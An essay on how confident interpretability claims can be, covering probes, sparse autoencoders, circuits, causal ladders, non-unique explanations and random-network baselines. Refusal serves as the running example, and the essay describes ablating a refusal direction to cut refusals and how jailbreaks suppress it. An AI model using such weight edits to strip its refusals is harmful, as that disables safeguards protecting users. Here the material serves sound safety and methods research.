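# How confident should published interpretability claims be? Evidence, grading and practice

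## What interpretability papers claim, and what it means to grade a claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network, as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine its behaviour. These weights are not written rules that a person could read and check. To find out how a trained network does something, researchers have to measure its internal states, change them, and draw conclusions from the results.

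Those arguments lead to claims of very different strength. A paper may report that some information is present inside a model, that changing one component changes the output, or that it has identified the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that work called mechanistic interpretability supports quite different conclusions, and that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it. This matters in practice because much of this research aims at safety. A company that has found the part of a model responsible for deception is in a better position than one that has found something that tends to accompany deception, but the two findings can look alike in a summary.

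### The basic methods

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a mid-sized model, the list contains several thousand numbers. The list for the last word of "How do I pick a lock?" reflects the word, the question around it and perhaps something about the coming answer, but the individual numbers don't necessarily mean anything to a person.

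A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the field should adopt the vocabulary of causal inference, gives the example of sentiment. A researcher runs positive and negative texts through a model, collects the activations at layer 12, and fits a classifier that gets 92% of new texts right.

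A probe needs labels, so it can only look for what the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels. It learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Training in the standard version minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. The activation for a word in a chemistry question might be the sum of an item that is active on chemistry and another that is active on questions. People, or a second language model, add these descriptions afterwards by looking at the texts on which each item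 is most active. Researchers use the word "feature" for such an item, or for any other direction in the space of activations that they take to represent a concept.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. The standard small example is repetition. After the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced this behaviour in a two-layer model to two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One head writes information about each token onto the token after it, so C carries information about B. The other head, working at the second B, uses that information to locate C and predicts it again.

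Ablation tests such an explanation by removing a component's contribution. The researcher sets it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. If the model relies on both heads to predict C, ablating either one should disrupt that prediction.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the researcher records an activation while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", inserts it at the same place in a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the patched activation carried something that the model uses to name the city.

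Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computed a direction for refusal from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. It averaged the last-token activations within each group, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaled the difference to length one, giving a vector r. Adding a positive multiple of r to an activation h should make the model more likely to refuse. Ablating the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along r, which leaves h − (h·r)r.

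### Three kinds of claim about one refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to build a weapon, and the model refuses. Refusal is a convenient case to follow because several groups have studied it with all of these methods. Much of the work builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal.

A representational claim says that some information is present in the activations, here that the activations at a certain layer show whether the model will refuse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which repeated the 2024 experiment, found that at layer 11 the harmful requests the model refused and the benign ones it answered separated cleanly along the refusal direction. Someone who accepts this claim can use the activations for a new prompt of the same sort to predict, before the model responds, whether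 it is likely to refuse. The claim does not cover what would happen if somebody altered those activations.

A causal claim fills that gap by stating that changing a given internal component changes the behaviour in a specified way. In the same study, ablating the refusal direction reduced the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 68% to 20%, while refusals of benign requests stayed at zero. A reader can now predict that removing this direction will eliminate most refusals on similar prompts.

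A completeness claim is the stronger claim that the described mechanism accounts for all of a behaviour, or for a stated share of it. If one direction accounted for all refusal, removing it would leave no refusals, every jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) would work by suppressing it, and it would be enough to explain which sort of refusal the user sees. None of these predictions fits the evidence well. After the ablation, the model still refused one request in five. There could be a second route to refusal, or the researchers may merely have estimated the direction imperfectly, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The same study found that over-refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request, sit among the answered prompts and away from refusals of harmful requests, so the direction misses one kind of refusal altogether.

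Other work supports the same conclusion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along eleven refusal directions, each from a different split of the data. All eleven produced refusals, but the dominant type of refusal changed with the direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two further complications from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a successfully jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses it.

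Published completeness claims often state what share of a behaviour is explained. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to cover. "We found the circuit for this task" is also a completeness claim, but it is far easier to refute than "we found a circuit that covers about 70% of this task".

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs. Questions of association are about whether A goes together with B. Questions of intervention are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about whether B would have been different, in a single case that has already happened, if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal as follows.

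| Rung | Question | Methods | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Probes, SAEs, automatic labels for features | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching, steering, most circuit discovery | "This change alters refusal under the conditions tested" | "This is the refusal mechanism", or "this will hold for new jailbreaks" |
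| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have produced a refusal? | Intervention plus an explicit model of what stays fixed | "In this run, the change would have produced a refusal" | The same statement about other prompts |

Refusal illustrates the gap between the bottom rung and the middle one. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and mostly answer harmless ones, so in ordinary data a probe for "will refuse" and a probe for "is harmful" would score about equally well. A researcher trying to train a refusal probe could end up with a harmfulness probe instead. If harmfulness and refusal are separate inside the model, as Zhao and colleagues found, the mistake shows only when a jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request, which is when somebody might be relying on the probe.

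An intervention rules out this sort of confusion for the change actually made, but its result is usually an average over a set of prompts. A drop from 68% to 20% doesn't show which requests had a different outcome, or whether the model normally uses that direction to refuse. Steering can push a network into states it never reaches on its own, so Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle, useful whether or not the model itself computes with it.

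The top rung, counterfactuals, is harder to make sense of when the object is a computer program. A researcher can rerun a jailbroken prompt with an altered activation and see whether the output is a refusal. With random sampling switched off, the answer is exact for that prompt. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the observed run whatever background factors produced it, make the change, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, the rerun doesn't qualify because patching an activation performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

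The objection seems right for claims about concepts, such as "Had the model registered the request as harmful, it would have refused." An activation copied from another prompt brings along everything else that prompt contained, and the experiment gives no way to tell which parts should have stayed the same. The objection looks weaker for a claim about the raw numbers in a single run. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

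The three kinds of claim fit the ladder only roughly. A representational claim sits on the bottom rung as long as "present" means no more than "decodable", and a causal claim about average behaviour sits on the middle rung. A completeness claim does not correspond to the top rung, because saying that a circuit is *the* mechanism requires ruling out other circuits that would produce the same effects, and even top-rung evidence does not do that on its own.

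Researchers also place some of the field's common words on different rungs. For Barez and colleagues, a successful probe supports saying that a property "is encoded". Joshi and colleagues allow only "decodable", and count "encodes" among the words that can carry a counterfactual meaning. The two groups also differ on "necessary". Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of a behaviour that disappears under ablation, which is 1 − 20/68, or about 0.71, for the refusal figures above. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a particular input and put it on the top rung. Either convention would work, but a reader who sees "necessary" unexplained in an abstract can't tell which one is meant.

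### Calibration

Sorting claims by kind shows what evidence each one needs, but not how sure anyone should be that a given claim is true. The usual standard for judging stated confidence is calibration, which is how closely the confidence people state matches the share of their claims that hold up.

A well-calibrated research group that publishes 20 claims with 90% confidence in each should expect about 18 to hold. If later tests support only 14, or 70%, the group was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If every claim really had a 90% chance of holding and the outcomes were independent, 14 or fewer would hold in only about one in ninety such batches. Sixteen or fewer would hold about 13% of the time, so that result would prove little. But the outcomes may not be independent, because claims from one group often rely on one method, and a flaw in it can invalidate several at once. A short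 track record is therefore weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Well-calibrated grades can still be unhelpful. A group that graded all 20 claims at 70% would have been perfectly calibrated here, but readers would not have known which six to doubt. Useful grades also have to separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

The calculation requires a definition of "hold up." The refusal result could hold up on the same model with new prompts but fail on another model, or it could hold up on both models but fail against a new jailbreak. Unless the claim specifies which of these cases it covers, its defenders and critics can grade it as they like.

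Interpretability papers mostly express confidence through their choice of verb, and few give a percentage. Joshi and colleagues, who compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them, use "calibration" for the match between the two. A paper that writes "decodable" based on a probe result is calibrated in their sense even if the probe fails on the next dataset. Careful wording keeps a claim within what its type of evidence can support, but only rerunning the test shows whether the evidence itself was good.

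### What a grade attaches to

Most quality signals available to readers, such as the venue, the laboratory's name and whether the work was peer reviewed, apply to whole papers. Barez and colleagues print references to formally published work in orange and all others in green, and they warn that green does not mean less reliable. Readers cannot use such a label to decide which of a paper's claims to believe. A paper on refusal might contain a probe result that nobody disputes, a steering result that works on the models tested, and a claim in its title that a single direction explains everything. Any single grade for that paper would be too low for the probe result or too high for the title's claim. Joshi and colleagues assessed 50 papers by splitting them into 186 claims and judging each separately.

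A single claim can combine an effect and an explanation that deserve very different levels of confidence. Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating the refusal direction sharply reduces refusals, and a later study also found a large drop, so this effect is well supported. The claim that refusal *is* a single direction inside the model has much weaker support, for the reasons given above. Papers often put the effect and the explanation in the same sentence. *Minionese* credits the 2024 paper with having "established" that one direction mediates refusal, and a few lines later describes the work that challenges the single-direction assumption. A reader who trusts both parts of that sentence equally will trust the experiment too little or the explanation too much. The effect is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an attacker with access to the weights could remove a model's refusals,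 but someone who wants to know whether a new jailbreak will succeed needs the explanation.

How should researchers, laboratories and readers grade each kind of claim, given the evidence it needs, and how do they grade claims in practice?

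## Theory: when several explanations fit the same evidence

An explanation of a network can pass every test and still be wrong, because a different explanation might pass the same tests. Suppose we can measure only the sum of two numbers, a and b, and it is 10. Repeating the measurement will never show whether a is 3 or 7. The pairs that fit, such as (3, 7) and (6, 4), form an equivalence class, which is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines its value. Here the sum is identifiable, but a is not.

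A new kind of test can split an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. So whether an explanation is identifiable depends on both the network and the experiments researchers can run.

### Two circuits for one function

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Circuit P computes it by checking that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND). Circuit Q checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and gives 1 if either is true.

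| A | B | P: OR | P: NAND | P's output | Q: A but not B | Q: B but not A | Q's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits give the same output in every row, so no test that only compares inputs with outputs can separate them. Activation patching can separate them by replacing one intermediate value in a run on (1, 1) with its value from a run on (0, 0). In circuit P, replacing the NAND value changes both that value and the output from 0 to 1. In circuit Q, both intermediate values are 0 in both runs, so replacing either one has no effect.

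That test works because somebody has already worked out where each gate is. Suppose a network contains both circuits and outputs 1 whenever either does. Each circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, so each would get a perfect score for faithfulness, the usual measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model. Ablating either circuit doesn't change the output, because the other still gives the right answer. A researcher who found P first could report it as "the circuit for XOR" and miss half the network.

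### An exhaustive search

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to try nearly every explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each of the 85 by assigning every neuron a logic gate that matched its activations. The 85 sub-networks had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

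Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network where it might be running. They tested each placement by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, they replaced the values of the neurons that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables with their values from another input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and counted how often the two outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 placements, some for each algorithm, where the outputs agreed every time.

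Some of these explanations hardly differ. The researchers list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in a second XOR network, and several differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. Others describe quite different computations. One neuron in that circuit has a low activation when both inputs are 1, an intermediate one when both are 0, and a high one when exactly one input is 1. If the intermediate level counts as on, the neuron just passes along a NAND value from the previous layer. If it counts as off, the neuron has already computed XOR and the output neuron only copies it. Both readings fit every activation. A description with three levels would avoid the choice, so part of the ambiguity here comes from treating the neuron as a binary gate.

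Ambiguity increased with network size within the range tested, although all of these networks were very small and might be unusually ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest candidate didn't resolve the ambiguity, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

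The problem may be less severe in larger models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the huge single-task counts shouldn't be extrapolated to them. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but they say that somebody would have to show why the problem goes away. A perfect score therefore isn't evidence of uniqueness by default, though these experiments can't show how many rivals a particular published circuit has.

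### Matching a network to any algorithm

Searching for an algorithm inside a network is a form of causal abstraction, which treats a network as implementing a simpler algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. In a large model, the algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers recode a layer's activations into a new set of numbers and assign a block of those numbers to each variable. The recoding must be reversible so that they can swap values among the new numbers and translate the result back into activations. They usually learn the recoding from data and restrict it to linear functions, such as rotations.

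Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if any reversible recoding will do, then every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
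- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the input can still be recovered from the activations at any layer. The third means that for any output the algorithm could give, some activations make the network produce it. If the recoding is unrestricted, researchers can construct one that recovers the input, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and picks activations that produce that output. The match would then come mostly from the recoding and provide very little evidence about the network.

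The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if the weights are exact real numbers. They expect the third to fail only rarely in practice, although it can fail in theory because some models cannot produce every possible output.

They also tested the idea on a task where a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a sufficiently complex neural network as the recoding, a simple algorithm for the task matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. It also matched two smaller models that never learned the task.

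Sutter and colleagues themselves give the natural reply, which is to restrict the recoding again. Linear recodings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. A linear match is therefore informative, but only if we accept that the model stores the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. Linear recodings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

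Another restriction requires the recoding to work on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect recoding exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned recoding on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. This looks like the more useful restriction, since researchers can check it without first settling how networks store information.

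Neither restriction makes the explanation unique. The 159 placements in the XOR network used plain groups of neurons, with no learned recoding at all.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, but researchers can fairly easily train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations and compare their features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to test whether the features are canonical, by which they mean unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

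To test completeness, they trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, it must have supplied something missing. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, where the nearest features scored about 0.3.

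Later work's figure of about a third for the share of a larger dictionary's features that are absent from a smaller one comes from an earlier post by two of the same researchers. In that post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) put the share at 35%. In the pair of dictionaries they describe in most detail, 657 of 1,536 features (43%) were new. They call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, so neither percentage deserves much weight. The underlying finding is firmer, since 628 of those 657 features improved the reconstruction when they added them one at a time.

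Larger dictionaries also contain features that break down into smaller parts. If activations represent three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine could store every combination and represent the blue square with one active feature. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for this in practice by training a second autoencoder on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

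Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately, but the features it learns also depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines its weights before training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000, trained on Llama 3 8B, were shared across seeds.

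Other studies report much more overlap. Leask and colleagues matched 94% of features between dictionaries of the same size. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The type of autoencoder explains some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that the standard version is more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. In the GPT-2 experiments, the standard version also had noticeably worse reconstruction.

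Even after ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of the TopK features almost never reappeared under other seeds. But the unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some of the stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

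The unstable features also have more in common across seeds than a feature-by-feature comparison reveals. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features was a good approximation of the subspace in other runs. Similarly, two people can draw different axes on the same tabletop, and both sets will span the same surface. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

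This shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but the researchers don't claim that it explains all of them in real models. The subspace in GPT-2 was also large. By their measure, its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so knowing that a feature lies somewhere inside it doesn't narrow it down much.

### Which claims survive

A claim avoids this problem if it holds under every explanation that fits the evidence. Measured effects easily meet this condition. For example, refusals dropped when researchers ablated the refusal direction, and that is true of the tested model and prompts whichever mechanism caused the drop.

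When rival explanations make the same prediction, we don't need to know which one is right to make it. Circuits P and Q give the same output for every input, but damage can affect them differently. If P's NAND gate gets stuck at 1, P gives the wrong answer on (1, 1), while Q has no NAND gate to break. Non-uniqueness therefore matters little when predicting how an unmodified model will behave on familiar inputs, but it matters much more when trying to remove a dangerous capability by deleting its circuit, since a second circuit might keep the capability going.

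Claims about shared subspaces can hold where claims about single features fail, provided researchers have compared several runs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advising researchers to look for whatever stays the same when the details change. Sometimes that is a subspace. In other work they cite, the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. Researchers should therefore test in each case the level at which an explanation is stable.

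A good fit alone doesn't justify claims about "the" mechanism or "the" features. A perfect score raises confidence in every explanation that achieves it, but gives no reason to prefer one to another. If two explanations fit equally well, only one can be right, and nothing else favours either, we should be at most 50% confident in the published one. Méloux and colleagues list six well-known papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, and know of no circuit paper that states uniqueness as an assumption.

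One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. I think the comparison helps only when the rival explanations agree on everything that users care about, and P and Q don't. Researchers who take the pragmatic view can still report "a useful circuit" rather than "the circuit", and state which uses they have tested.

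Claims that a model doesn't represent something are also weak. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, the model may still represent deception. GPT-2 represented "make sure" even though the smallest dictionary had no feature for it. Searching larger dictionaries and several seeds would make the result more convincing, but Leask and colleagues found no size at which a dictionary could be called complete.

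## Tests against random networks and known answers

A good fit is even weaker evidence if the method also produces one when there is nothing to find. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method meant to reveal what networks learn should find almost nothing in it. Researchers call this kind of comparison a null baseline.

A good score is stronger evidence for a claim when it would rarely occur if the claim were false. Suppose 95% of the dictionaries that capture a model's real features pass some test, but so do 90% of those that don't. Someone who starts out 50% confident in a dictionary and learns that it passed should end up only 51% confident. If just 5% of the bad dictionaries passed, the same result would justify 95% confidence. Telling these cases apart requires a baseline, which is an estimate of how often bad dictionaries pass.

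### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, it doesn't depend on them, so it can't help anyone debug the model.

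Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. Such problems were hard to notice by looking at the maps. With two other methods, a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps had dropped to about zero.

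The result also depended on the images. When a picture contains one object, a saliency map may highlight that object whether the network is trained or random, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test. A method can therefore fail a comparison with random networks because of the images used in the test.

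In a similar test from brain imaging, described in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. A scan can contain 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and analysts test each one for activity. With a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone would produce about 130 false positives. The researchers found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity, but none remained after they corrected for the number of tests, even at much looser thresholds.

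About a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* skipped this correction. Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how researchers think about the problem.

### Interpretability as statistical inference

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that a full analysis returns from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They produced one by running 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

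Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. A harder problem is that a probe classified sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. Random layers transform a text but preserve information about it, so a probe can still detect which words the text contained.

The trained network's score should therefore be compared with the scores of randomised networks, not with chance. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and counting the number, k, that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If none of 20 randomised copies scores at least as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

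Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The advantage over the copies did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations of places.** In a small Pythia model, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on entry) and randomised the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered that to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

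Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information. Part-of-speech information, for example, is largely available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through layers with random weights. It is therefore still correct to say that the information is decodable from the layer, but the probe's accuracy gives little reason to think that the layer computes anything about parts of speech.

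The broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, such as what the model would output if an activation were zero, which kinds of explanation they are considering, and how they measure error. The best explanation e minimises

L(e) = E[D(q(model), Sₑ(q))],

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set, q(model) is the model's true answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the gap between them. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness both fit this form, with different questions. Researchers would then report the remaining error, any rival explanations that do equally well, how much the result varies with the data and seed, and how it compares with randomised networks.

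Null baselines cover only part of this list. A circuit could beat every random network and still have many rival explanations, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, but not engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness, because a usefulness benchmark without a baseline can also produce false positives.

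### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In most copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

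The score they examined most closely comes from automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of each feature. To test a description, a language model uses it to judge which marked words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random and trained networks scored about equally well. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The description scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so the procedure can give a low score when its input has no consistent structure.

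The structure of language may explain the high scores. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and enters the network as the same vector each time. A random network transforms that vector fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can assign the word its own feature, which "the word serendipitous" describes very well. Experiments on toy data made this explanation plausible, but Heap and colleagues leave the cause open.

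A simple measurement, the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. It is defined as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower, and features didn't become more complex with depth. The control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy is informative only when the features also have good descriptions.

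The interpretability score separated trained from random networks better in small models, where the random networks scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. The failure therefore seems to get worse with model size, at least within the Pythia family.

### 3,200 known features and three frozen baselines

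In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, giving each a dictionary of exactly the right size and a target of 20 active features.

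When all the true features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. High explained variance is compatible with low recovery because, with the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, which may well be what a safety researcher is looking for.

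TopK's near-perfect score shows that the features in the simpler data could be found. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

They then moved to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature. Each baseline restricts one of these parts and trains the rest as usual:

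- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when the autoencoder uses each one.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, so a random projection largely decides which texts activate each feature. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

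The best baselines scored close to full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). If these standard metrics detect learned features, full training should score much higher than the baselines. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether transferring features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answers about other facts about Paris.

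Those figures come from one layer of Gemma, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The next table has the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on that layer.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
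| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On Llama, the best baselines came within about 0.03 of full training on single-feature probing and 0.015 on editing. The researchers don't report interpretability scores for that model.

The word "match" in the paper's abstract is a bit strong. With three seeds per comparison, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the margins were often small, and a frozen decoder's single best feature got about 87% of the way from chance to the fully trained score.

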